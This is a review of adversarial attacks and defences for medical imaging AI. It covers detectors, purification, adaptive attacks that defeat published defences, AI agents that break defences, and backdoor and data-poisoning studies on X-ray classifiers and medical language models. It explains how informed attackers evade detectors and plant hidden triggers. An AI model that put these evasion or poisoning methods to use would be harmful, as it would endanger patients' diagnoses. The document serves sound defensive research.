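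Lee and colleagues combined the distances from several layers and tested the detector on small everyday photographs. It caught 95.8% of images altered by one strong attack, at a threshold that rejected 5% of normal images. Results on medical images at first looked even better. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) reports that simple detectors reached an AUC of over 98%, because attacked scans had features clearly different from those of normal ones. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. A hospital can't predict its false alarm rate from AUC alone, because that rate depends on the threshold.

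Such detectors depend closely on one classifier's design, as *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) points out. If the vendor updates the model, someone has to recalculate the averages and the threshold.

Detectors can also react to untampered images from unusual patients. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained a network to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays that showed no medical devices. They then measured how well Mahalanobis distance separated those X-rays from ones showing pacemakers. The AUC was 57.1% at the last hidden layer, where researchers usually measure the distance, and 75.1% at the best layer. When they trained on men and tested on women, the figures were 55.6% and 72.2%, and a different layer was best.

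These numbers show that the detector is weak at identifying unfamiliar patients and would still raise false tampering alarms more often for people with pacemakers. Including such patients when calculating the averages should help, but some kinds of patient will always be rare in the training set.

### Adding a little random noise

Another type of detector uses only the model's answers. It relies on adversarial changes being small and precisely tuned, while the signs of disease in a scan are usually larger and harder to disrupt. A little random noise should therefore affect the attack more than the diagnosis.

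Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on models that output one number between 0 (healthy) and 1 (diseased). The detector records the output for the scan as it arrived, adds random noise to every pixel and runs the model again. It does this eight times, takes the median, and raises an alarm if the output has moved by more than

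θ = 2 × std(t)

where t stands for the shifts that the same noise causes in clean images. If those shifts followed a bell curve, about 95% of clean images would stay within the threshold.

The noise had a strength of 0.03, or 3% of the brightness range, while most of the attacks changed pixels by 0.001 to 0.01. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, a clean image scored 0.837 against its noisy version. The attacker's pattern by itself scored only 0.137.

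The tests used children's chest X-rays (pneumonia or normal), brain MRI (tumour or healthy) and photographs of the retina (any disease or healthy). For each collection, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska adapted three standard networks, ResNet50V2, InceptionV3 and ViT-B16. They attacked every model with PGD and three other well-known methods: FGSM (which alters the image in a single step), BIM (which uses several steps) and DeepFool (which looks for the smallest change that flips the model's answer). The table gives the share of attacked images caught, then the share of clean images wrongly flagged, averaged over the four attacks.

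| Network | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% / 2.5% | 97.9% / 2.2% | 93.0% / 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% / 3.7% | 98.1% / 1.8% | 93.7% / 4.4% |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2% / 4.0% | 94.1% / 2.2% | 89.0% / 2.3% |

Overall, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and flagged 3.0% of clean ones. Its lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM on the retina images. Mahalanobis detectors caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms on every model.

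These averages exclude images the model had misclassified before any attack and images where the attack failed to change the answer. Leaving out failed attacks is defensible if the aim is to prevent wrong diagnoses, but a hospital would still want to know about them. The researchers also ran a test that included the missing cases for one model, the ResNet on chest X-rays, using a threshold they set by hand. Detection was 93.8% with failed attacks included and 86.1% when the misclassified images were added as well. The false-positive rate was 3.0% both times.

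The drop to 86.1% is less worrying than it looks because it comes from 67 images that the model already got wrong. The detector caught only about 15 of them, but an attacker had little reason to change these images, so there may have been little tampering to find.

Detection was best, at 98.0% with 1.8% false positives, on the X-rays where the model's original output was within 0.2 of the correct answer. Only 429 of the 624 test images met that standard, so a hospital that tried to exploit this by ignoring the model whenever it was unsure would get no answer for nearly a third of patients. The hospital also wouldn't know the correct answers, so it would have to rely on the model's confidence and would let through some confident mistakes.

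A bigger concern is that the attacks stopped as soon as the model's answer flipped. This probably left many images only just on the wrong side of the line between healthy and diseased, where a little noise can easily push them back. An attack that carried on might be harder to undo. Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, tested a defence based on the opposite observation, that small random noise changes a model's internal features unusually little when the image is adversarial. Both observations could be true of different attacks, in which case a threshold set for one kind would miss the other.

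Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska conclude that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their method. They reason that an attack that survives noise is hard to make, but they don't report trying to make one. They accept that the method would be less resistant to an attacker who adds a whole patch to an image, though they expect a radiologist to notice the patch. The 94.8% therefore applies to attackers who don't know about the detector, and other detectors with good early results have failed against attackers who knew about them.

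### How many of the alarms would be real?

Suppose a hospital's model reads 100,000 images a year and someone has tampered with 10 of them. At the October 2026 detector's average rates, the hospital can expect

10 × 94.8% ≈ 9.5 real alarms

99,990 × 3.0% ≈ 3,000 false alarms

Only about one in 320 alarms is real. Staff would get about eight alarms a day, with a real one every five or six weeks. If each alarm took five minutes to check, they would spend 250 hours a year finding nine altered images. They would probably stop checking carefully, and if they dismissed half the alarms, the 94.8% detection rate would fall to about 47% in practice.

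Moving the threshold changes the balance between detecting tampered images and raising false alarms, as the table below shows for some alternatives. The false-alarm figures for one and three standard deviations assume a bell curve, and the 80% detection rate at three standard deviations is invented.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks caught (of 10) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
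|---|---|---|---|
| Shift above 1 standard deviation | at most 10 | about 32,000 | 0.03% |
| Shift above 2 standard deviations (as measured) | 9.5 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Shift above 3 standard deviations | 8 | 270 | 3% |
| Two unrelated detectors must both agree | 9 | 90 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold to one standard deviation would catch at most one more attack and add about 29,000 false alarms. A second detector with the same error rates would clear 97% of the false alarms and lose only about 5% of the real ones, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's. In practice, a blurred or borderline scan is likely to cause false alarms in both. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 1,500 would remain and only 0.6% of alarms would be real. Running the same noise test again would help even less, since it already uses the median of eight tries.

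For half of the alarms to be real, a detector's false-positive rate would have to be about one in 10,500. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing about 32,000 clean images without a false alarm. The chest X-ray test set had only 624 images.

The same detector's alarms are much more likely to be correct where tampering is more common. If one image in 100 were altered, perhaps among scans that an insurer already considers suspicious, about 24% of alarms would be correct. The detector may therefore be more useful for auditing a selected group of scans than for screening every patient.

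### Cleaning the image instead

Because so few alarms are real, a hospital could skip the investigation and use purification, which means removing any tampering from a scan before it reaches the model. Purification doesn't change the model's weights, but it can change the input for every patient, so the hospital still has to validate the purification step and the model together.

Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, which learn to turn noisy images back into realistic ones. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the basic method, DiffPure. The system first mixes the scan x with random noise z:

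x_t = √a × x + √(1 − a) × z

where a is close to 1 for a little noise and close to 0 for a lot. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, and the classifier reads the result. With luck, the attacker's pattern gets lost in the noise and does not come back. There has to be enough noise to drown the attack but not so much that it destroys what the label depends on. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, argue that using the same amount everywhere is a basic flaw, because it damages normal pixels along with the altered ones. Their version varies the noise across the image.

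*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Ankile, Midgley and Weisshaar, 2023) reports an early medical test on small images of lymph-node tissue, half of them containing cancer. An attack with a budget of 2/255 cut the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 6%. Purification restored it to 75% and left accuracy on untouched images close to 87%. Adding noise without the diffusion step gave 58% accuracy under attack and 66% on untouched images. Ankile and colleagues call their attacks adaptive but don't explain how they took the purifier into account.

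*MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) tries to spare clean scans by purifying only suspicious ones. Its detector is a network that learned to fill in hidden parts of normal brain MRI scans. A scan that the network reconstructs badly is suspicious, and the worse the reconstruction, the more the scan is purified. On 3,000 brain scans, accuracy under a PGD attack was 87.33%, compared with 49.50% for an adversarially trained model. On clean scans, accuracy was 97.67%, compared with 98.33% for the adversarially trained model.

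The detector always flags the 18% of scans with the worst reconstructions. In a hospital with no attacker, it would send nearly one scan in five through the purifier unnecessarily. In a test where every scan has been tampered with, it would purify fewer than one in five, which can't by itself explain a gain of 38 points. Karami and colleagues don't explain the rest of the gain. They leave adaptive attacks to future work and consider purification still too slow for real-time use.

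Fime and colleagues' independent test of two defences was more sobering. One, CLIPure, cleans the list of numbers that a vision-language model makes from the image instead of the image itself. The other, TTC, is the defence mentioned above that looks for unusual stability. When it finds any, it adds a change of its own to push the image away from the attacker's result. CLIPure made the model take about 1.8 times as long per image and TTC about 1.2 times. These are the accuracies of their best undefended model on CT slices of organs, under PGD attacks of three strengths:

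| Defence | Weak attack | Medium attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 64.4% | 49.1% |
| CLIPure | 73.8% | 63.3% | 53.2% |
| TTC | 21.0% | 20.0% | 16.2% |

CLIPure made little difference and TTC did a lot of harm. Both did better on bowel pathology slides, where they added 4 to 10 points against the medium and strong attacks. On kidney cells, TTC seemed to raise accuracy from almost nothing to 32.07%, but the figure was exactly the same for all four types of attack at all three strengths, most likely because the model was giving every image the same label. Fime and colleagues conclude that both defences reduce the effects of attacks, which overstates their own results.

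In *Purifying medical images with generative adversarial networks*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026) use a different kind of image generator. They report better results than existing purifiers and adversarial training, but these results are for standard attacks. They describe their work as the first use of purification in medical imaging, though Ankile and colleagues published a medical image purifier three years earlier.

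### Can cleaning erase a small lesion?

Purification, which is meant to remove tampering while preserving the rest of the image, can probably erase lesions too, because other researchers use almost the same procedure to erase them on purpose. In *Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection as a Bayesian Inverse Problem with Diffusion Prior*, Roy, Dorent and Burgos (2026) train a diffusion model on healthy brains only. Given a scan with a tumour, the model produces a picture of how the same brain might look without one, and the differences between the two images show where the tumour is. *OpenMAP-HIE* (2026), on brain injury in newborns, reports that intermediate amounts of noise partly suppress the injury while preserving the rest of the baby's anatomy.

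The risk of erasing an abnormality grows with the amount of noise added. In *Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (2024), a low noise setting reproduced healthy images best but was worse than chance at exposing abnormalities, with an AUC of 43.5%. Higher settings raised the AUC to as much as 63.8% but made the images less faithful. Purifiers are meant to add little noise, which should make erasure rarer.

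A purifier can also learn from scans of sick patients, which should help a good deal. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025) reports that a model can become much worse at finding anomalies if even 3% of its supposedly healthy training scans contain disease. One plausible reason is that the model learns to reproduce the anomalies, as a purifier should. Rare diseases and very small lesions would still be poorly represented.

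Studies of other image-processing software also suggest that cleaning an image can hide lesions. *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?* (2026) examined software that sharpens coarse brain MRI, using 2,597 lesions in 29 people. The software mainly failed by losing small real lesions, and it added few false ones. Learned methods lost fewer real lesions than simple interpolation did. *One Step Is Optimal* (2026) used a mathematical stand-in for a human reader to measure how visible lesions were in low-dose CT before and after noise removal. At the highest contrast tested, lesions became harder to detect in all 27 runs. Neither study involved an attacker or tested a purifier, so neither shows how often purification would hide a lesion.

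Ankile and colleagues saw their purifier destroy some details in a tissue image. In their dataset, an image is correctly labelled "cancer" if even one pixel in its central area is cancerous, so a very small loss could matter. Overall accuracy would barely change if a purifier hid a few tiny tumours, and neither they nor Karami and colleagues report sensitivity by lesion size.

*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) adds that a purifier should also preserve the classifier's answers on unfamiliar images, which can't be checked by testing on familiar ones. A hospital would therefore need to test the purifier on scans from another site as well as on small lesions. Whatever the results, it should keep the original scan and show that one to the radiologist. It could also run the model on both the original and purified scans and treat a disagreement as a sign of possible tampering,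 though this brings back the problem of false alarms.

### What should a hospital do with a flagged scan?

Since nearly all alarms will be false, a flag should not lead anyone to delete the scan or accuse a colleague. The safest response is to withhold the model's answer and have a clinician read the original image without it. The scan must keep its place in the queue or move up. Otherwise, if the model's job is to put urgent cases first, a false alarm could make a patient with a collapsed lung wait longer.

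Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska found that noise usually moves an attacked image back towards its original class, so the model's answer after noise is a useful clue. But for a genuine scan with a faint lesion, the model's first answer may be right and its answer after noise or cleaning wrong. Software should therefore not simply replace a suspicious answer with the later one.

The next step is to check whether the file has changed. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* lists places where someone could alter a pathology image, from the glass slide and the scanner to the archive and the software that prepares the image for the model. Staff can compare the flagged file with the copy on the scanner, if one still exists, and digital signatures would make this check quicker and more reliable. A mismatch is much stronger evidence of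 tampering than a detector's score, although ordinary compression can also cause one. If the copies match, the image probably did not change after it left the scanner, but someone could still have tampered with the slide holder or the glass cover. Taking a new image would help settle that. Rescanning a slide or photographing an eye again is easy, but a repeat CT exposes the patient to more radiation, and an alarm that is wrong 99.7% of the time is not enough to justify it.

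## Do the defences hold when the attacker knows about them?

Most medical imaging defences tested against an informed attacker did far worse than in their original tests, and some gave almost no protection. Randomised smoothing is an exception within its certified radius, because its proof covers every attack up to that size. Adversarial training has also held up better than most, but it protects a model only partly.

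### Why a fixed attack gives too high a score

A fixed attack, such as standard PGD, searches for a change that fools the diagnostic model but ignores the defence. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 permitted changes would make a model miss a certain tumour, and that a detector flags 9,900 of them. An attack that ignores the detector will usually find one of the 9,900, so the measured detection rate would be about 99%. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for one of the other 100 and get through every time.

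Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that a defence works, because the tester may have chosen a poor attack.

Security researchers also assume that the attacker knows the defence. Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The assumption suits medicine because a hospital can change a leaked password in minutes but must validate a replacement model or defence before using it on patients. Athalye and colleagues gave their attacker the model's design, its weights and the defence, and withheld only the random numbers that some defences generate for each image, which are most like a cipher's key.

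### How researchers broke the early defences

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They considered three attackers: one who did not know about the detector, one who knew how it worked but did not have the trained version, and one who had full access to it. Six detectors did much worse than their inventors believed even against the first attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the inventors had. Against the attacker with full access, five detectors added no protection, three added a little and two helped only on simple images.

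The best of the ten detectors switched off parts of the network at random, ran each image through it many times and raised an alarm if the answers varied. It caught 95% of attacks on the photographs when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner first designed an attack to evade it, it still caught 60% of the altered images. They then worked out why their search for alterations had stalled, changed the search's goal and got past the detector 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the defence would have seemed fairly good.

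The random detector did make attacks harder. On the photographs, the changes had to be about five times larger, but they were still invisible. This is mildly encouraging for Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's noise detector, which also relies on randomness, though they did not test it against an informed attacker.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference in 2018 that were all claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. PGD changes each pixel according to the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the image. A defence can disrupt this calculation without making the model any harder to fool. Rounding the pixel values can make the gradient zero almost everywhere, random processing makes it different each time, and a very long chain of processing can make it too small or too large to use.

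Seven of the nine defences relied on such effects, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They estimated the gradients in other ways and broke six of these defences completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy on small photographs at a budget of about 8/255.

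Diffusion purifiers combine random noise with a long chain of processing, so ordinary PGD is probably a poor test of them. That makes MedFedPure's high accuracy on attacked brain scans hard to interpret.

Readers can sometimes tell from a paper's own results that an attack is not working. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs, such as a single-step attack that succeeds more often than one with many steps, or an attack that fails even when it can change the image without limit. The odd mammogram results of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues look suspicious for the second reason.

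Researchers responded by testing more of their new defences with adaptive attacks. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had passed such a test. They broke every one and found that most added no robustness.

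Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so their result does not mean that every defence fails. But all thirteen had passed review at leading conferences, and they did not leave out any that proved hard to break.

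They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. This is a further reason to doubt Gerhart and Iyangar's hybrid of adversarial training and filters. Outside medicine, many language model defences that stopped fixed prompts also failed against attackers who adapted to the defences.

### What AutoAttack standardised

The result of a PGD test depends on choices such as the size and number of steps, and bad choices make a model look robust. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) give the example of multiplying all of a classifier's internal scores by 1,000. Its answers stay the same, but its probabilities become so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD stalls.

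They designed AutoAttack to avoid such accidents. It runs four attacks in turn, with no settings for the tester to adjust. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, and one of these uses a measure of progress that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth uses only the model's outputs, so it can still work when the gradient is useless. An image counts as robust only if the model gets it right under all four attacks.

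Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and lower by more than 10% for 13 models. Using the same test also makes results from different papers easier to compare. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

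AutoAttack does not test every defence reliably. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses it to rank image models, but excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each image. These features often make an attack harder to compute without making the model much more robust, and testing such a model properly requires an attack designed for it. Mouton and colleagues' TRADES models have none of these features, so AutoAttack is a reasonable test of them. HyCAS adds randomness inside the network, so the 86.9% that Dhar and colleagues measured with AutoAttack may be too high.

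New defences can also exploit how AutoAttack defines success. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences that give a model extra labels that match no real class. A standard attack tries to make any wrong label score highest, and an extra label is the easiest to reach. Reaching it does the defender no real harm, so AutoAttack greatly overestimates how robust these models are.

AutoAttack also isn't designed to evade detectors. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple detectors caught nearly all the images AutoAttack altered at the usual budget of 8/255. A high detection rate against AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch someone trying to evade it. The same paper found that tests on small images tend to underestimate attacks, which is a concern for the many medical results on images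 only 32 pixels wide. This finding also weakens Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' suspicion that high resolution protected their mammogram models.

Defences that adapt to each image are particularly hard to test with a standard tool. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined a range of them case by case. None was significantly better than a fixed defence, and some weakened the model they were meant to protect while making it slower. Fime and colleagues' poor results for TTC on CT slices fit this pattern.

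### The main medical test

*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) warned that almost all proposed countermeasures stopped only some attacks or were easy to defeat once the attacker knew about them. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* by rebuilding five medical defences published between 2019 and 2021. They first repeated the original attacks and got results similar to those in the original papers. They then designed a new attack for each defence, keeping the changes to the images within the limit that the defence's inventors had used.

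The five defences work in different ways:

- MGM is a detector that looks for unusual activity in the network's last hidden layer, much as a Mahalanobis detector does.
- The ensemble averages the answers of several adversarially trained networks.
- The denoiser builds a noise-removing network into the classifier.
- RBF adds layers that are meant to be harder to mislead.
- GMM combines adversarial training with a separate check for each diagnosis.

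These are the accuracies for classification. The figures for MGM and GMM include the work of their detectors.

| Defence | Images | Clean | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, defended | Informed attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM | Chest X-ray, 14 conditions | 95.2% | 0% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Ensemble | Lung CT | 84.7% | 0% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Denoiser | Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 85.5% | 30.1% | 43.2% | 3% |
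| RBF | Chest X-ray, any condition | 84.6% | 62.3% | 50% | 22.9% |
| GMM | Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 79.5% | 0% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| GMM | Retinal OCT | 99% | 0% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

The informed attacks lowered accuracy by a further 50 points on average. The two defences that had looked best, MGM and the ensemble, lost the most. The others were already weak against the original attacks, and RBF did worse than no defence on chest X-rays.

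MGM wrongly flags about 5% of clean images. If each of those counts as an error, the detector loses 5 points on clean images and gains 90.4 on images altered by the original attack. By the break-even formula, a hospital would benefit from using it once attacked images make up about 5% of the total. Against the informed attack the gain is only 4 points, so attacked images would have to make up more than half of the total.

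Levy and colleagues also report that MGM's AUC for detecting attacked images fell from 96.9% to 0%. An AUC of zero means that every attacked image looked less suspicious than every clean one. In theory, a hospital could then flag images that look too normal, but an attacker who knew about that rule could aim for an ordinary score.

RBF was also tested on segmentation, where a model outlines an abnormality and the Dice score measures how well its outline overlaps with the correct one. The informed attack lowered the score from 82.9% on clean images to 18.5% for brain MRI, and from 77.6% to 22.1% for skin images. Under the original attack, the skin score was 83.3%, higher than on clean images, which suggests that the original attack was hardly working.

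The study is limited because Levy and colleagues attacked their own versions of the defences, and all the models are now at least five years old. For two of the defences, the ensemble and RBF, they replaced the original network with another because it performed poorly on their data, so those two results apply more to the general idea than to the exact published system. But the MGM and denoiser results do not depend on a substitute network, and both defences failed.

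Newer methods for cleaning images may not solve the problem. *Medusa* (2025) attacked a medical system that retrieves information to help a model interpret an image. Four cleaning methods, including the diffusion purifier DiffPure, reduced the success of the attacks only moderately.

### A medical defence that passed its own test

Levy and colleagues conclude that no current defence for medical imaging provides any security, but they tested only five, which is too few to support that conclusion. Two months earlier, *Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021) had reported a defence that still worked when attackers knew about it. The defence first compresses the image as a JPEG, which removes some of the fine detail that attackers use. A detector then examines features from several layers of the network, because Yao and colleagues had found that attackers could easily manipulate the deeper layers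 but left traces in the shallower ones. They trained the detector against attacks designed to evade it.

The Medical Aegis paper tested its detector on retinal photographs and children's chest X-rays with two network designs. Older detectors did very badly against an attack that imitated the features of normal images. On the retinal photographs, the Mahalanobis detector caught none of the attacked images at a threshold that flagged 10% of clean ones, while Medical Aegis caught them all. Even when the attacker had full access to Medical Aegis, its AUC was between 98.7% and 100%.

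This is the best result for a medical detector against informed attackers, but Yao and colleagues ran the test themselves, and their strongest attack was similar to the one they used to train the detector. Judging by Tramèr and colleagues' experience, an outside team with a fresh approach might fool it more often. Carlini and Wagner also found that detectors based on a second neural network were the easiest to fool, although adversarial training may make this one stronger. The threshold also flags 10% of clean images, which would cause far too many false alarms in a hospital.

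### Attacks that do not make small pixel changes

The tests so far mostly limited how much the attacker could change each pixel. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, instead used an image generator to produce a slightly different version of each X-ray, and steered it towards versions that the classifier got wrong. The changes follow patterns the generator learned from other images, so they look more natural than added noise and are harder to filter out.

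They tried several defences on a classifier that looks for multiple diseases. Its AUC on clean X-rays was 79.9%.

| Defence | AUC under PGD | AUC under generated changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 44.4% |
| Smoothing filter | 51.2% | 45.8% |
| JPEG compression | 53.3% | 46.5% |
| Adversarial training, 50% altered images | 57.7% | 49.4% |
| Adversarial training, 75% altered images | 59.9% | 53.6% |

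No defence came close to restoring the clean score. The strongest adversarial training recovered about a third of the score lost to PGD but only a quarter of that lost to generated changes.

Pal and colleagues say that they added their own generated images to the training set. If so, the model did little better than guessing even after being trained on this kind of attack, so the result doesn't show that training against pixel changes alone fails to protect against generated ones. Athalye and colleagues give clearer support for the general point that protection against one kind of change may not extend to another. They note that training only on changes with a per-pixel limit gives limited protection when the attacker's changes follow a different limit. A developer therefore can't assume that adversarial training covers a new kind of change, and adding examples of it may not be enough.

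Pal and colleagues also asked a clinician whether the generated changes altered the diagnosis. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of images in a simpler task, which involved only atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and for 73.8% in the multi-disease task that the table covers. In the other quarter of the multi-disease images, the generator may have changed the visible signs of disease, so a different answer from the model was not necessarily wrong. The table may therefore make the classifier look more vulnerable than it is. A larger group of radiologists would give a better estimate of how often the generated changes alter the diagnosis.

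### Would an attacker in a hospital know enough?

One objection to these tests is that few potential attackers would have the weights of a hospital's model. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) describes attackers with full knowledge as unlikely in medicine.

Levy and colleagues reply that an attacker could buy the product and extract the model from it. They cite research on stealing models but did not test extraction on a medical product, so they do not show how hard it would be. An attacker may not need to extract the model, because many medical classifiers start from public networks and public image collections. These make it easier to build a stand-in model and design attacks on it that also work on the real one.

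Attackers can defeat a defence without the defended model's weights by designing their attack on similar models they train themselves. Levy and colleagues attacked the denoiser in their study this way because its inventors had claimed only that it would resist attackers with limited knowledge. Accuracy still fell to 3%. Carlini and Wagner had similar success against the random detector they studied. On handwritten digits, 90% of the attacks they designed on one copy also worked on another copy trained on different data, and slightly larger changes to the images raised this to 98%.

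In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tried seven attacks on seven networks with four collections of medical images, but they never trained the networks on those images. The models could not have diagnosed the images properly even without an attack, so the results provide little evidence about a working medical classifier, despite the breadth of the tests. Attacks designed on one network succeeded about 81% of the time on others of the same general type, and combining several networks raised this to 92.3%.

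Attackers also need skill. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks because each defence needs its own. AI agents are changing this. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked agents to break published image defences by themselves. One agent broke 13% of the real defences, and another, which used a stronger language model, broke 21%. On simplified exercises, the first broke 75% and the second 54%. Language models have improved a lot since that test in March 2025, so the figures for real defences are probably higher now.

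The objection is reasonable as a claim about how likely an attack is, but it does not justify relying on a defence that works only while it stays secret, because a hospital cannot reliably know who has learned about it. Such a defence may still be worth having if it is cheap and stops careless attackers. Levy and colleagues would rather hospitals put their effort into secure networks and digital signatures.

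### What a convincing test must report

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) provides a checklist for testing defences. For a medical defence, the most important things to report are:

- The threat model, including exactly how much the attacker may change the image.
- Results against an informed attacker who has access to the whole defence, preferably from a team that did not invent it. Results against an attacker with limited knowledge are a useful addition.
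- Clean performance with the defence switched on, including sensitivity, specificity and false alarms. For detectors, Carlini and Wagner suggest giving at least the share of attacks caught when 1% of clean images raise an alarm.
- The effort spent on the attack, including its settings, its running time and the attempts that failed. *ATAC* (2025), which proposes a defence for a general image-and-text model, sets a good example. It describes two attacks designed to break its own method and reports how much each lowered robust accuracy and how many seconds it took per image.
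- The code and the trained model. Seven of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested had no public code, so they had to rebuild them. Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen of their defences, which let them test the systems that the inventors had actually built.

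## Can corrupted training data and hidden backdoors be found and removed?

Researchers have found or weakened many planted faults in laboratory tests, but most of their methods need something a hospital may not have, such as the full training set or an untampered copy of the model. Few of the tests involved an attacker who knew about the defence. The methods can also throw out good data or correct answers.

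### Why ordinary validation misses these faults

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) shows that a test on clean cases can miss a backdoor. Tamang trained small networks to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays, after putting a white square on 47 of the 4,708 training images and labelling them "normal". The networks classified 86.9% of clean test images correctly, compared with 86.6% for networks trained on unaltered data. But when the square appeared on an X-ray showing pneumonia, they classified it as normal 98.9% of the time.

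Faults in language models can go unnoticed in the same way. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large collection of text used to train language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (words or word fragments) with medical misinformation. The corrupted models were more likely to produce harmful medical text, yet they did as well as uncorrupted models on the standard benchmarks. People detected the harm by reading what the models wrote about the targeted subjects.

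A benchmark can expose a planted falsehood only if one of its questions touches on it. MedQA, a widely used medical exam set, has 1,273 test questions. The simplified map of medical knowledge in Alber and colleagues' study contains 416,302 relationships between concepts. If every MedQA question tested a different relationship, the exam would cover about 0.3% of them. A tester who knew the trigger or the subject of the falsehood could find the fault quickly, but the attacker has no reason to reveal either.

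### How few poisoned samples are enough?

Abtahi and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to compromise a model, whatever the size of the training set, but the table behind this estimate is less solid than the range suggests. Most of its figures come from general benchmarks or simulations, and its row for vision transformers cites a 2018 paper, although this type of image network dates from 2020. They explain the result by repetition, since 250 poisoned samples produce 750 to 1,250 exposures over three to five passes through the data. But clean samples are repeated just as often, so repetition doesn't explain why adding more of them would fail to dilute the poison.

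Other experiments used very different numbers of poisoned examples. Tamang's backdoor needed only 47 X-rays. On a larger set of everyday photographs, 500 poisoned images out of 50,000 gave an attack success rate of 91.7%. Khan and colleagues poisoned 5% of a training set that had 32 images per diagnosis, which is one or two images for each, but their attacker also controlled the training. Alber and colleagues needed roughly 1,750 fake articles to replace 0.001% of the 104.7 billion tokens that the larger of their models learned from, or about a million tokens.

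A range of 100 to 500 is therefore plausible for a simple image trigger, but the number depends on what the attacker wants and controls. These experiments used different data and models, so they don't show whether the absolute number matters more than the share.

Abtahi and colleagues suggest running several models side by side, from different vendors or successive updates, to detect poisoned training data. Staff would investigate if the models' outputs began to differ for one particular group of patients. The idea is untested, and the researchers don't know how many false alarms it would raise. It could also miss poisoning if the models had trained on the same poisoned public data and gave the same wrong answer.

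### Searching the training data

A developer who has the whole training set can search it for poisoned samples. Two well-known methods, both from 2018, examine the features that a trained network computes for each image. The network labels poisoned images by recognising the trigger, so their features can differ from those of genuine images with the same label.

The spectral signature method handles one label at a time. It averages the features of all the images with that label and finds the direction, v, in which they vary most. If many of the images contain the same trigger, v will tend to point from the genuine images towards the poisoned ones. Each image i, with features aᵢ, then gets the score

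sᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)²

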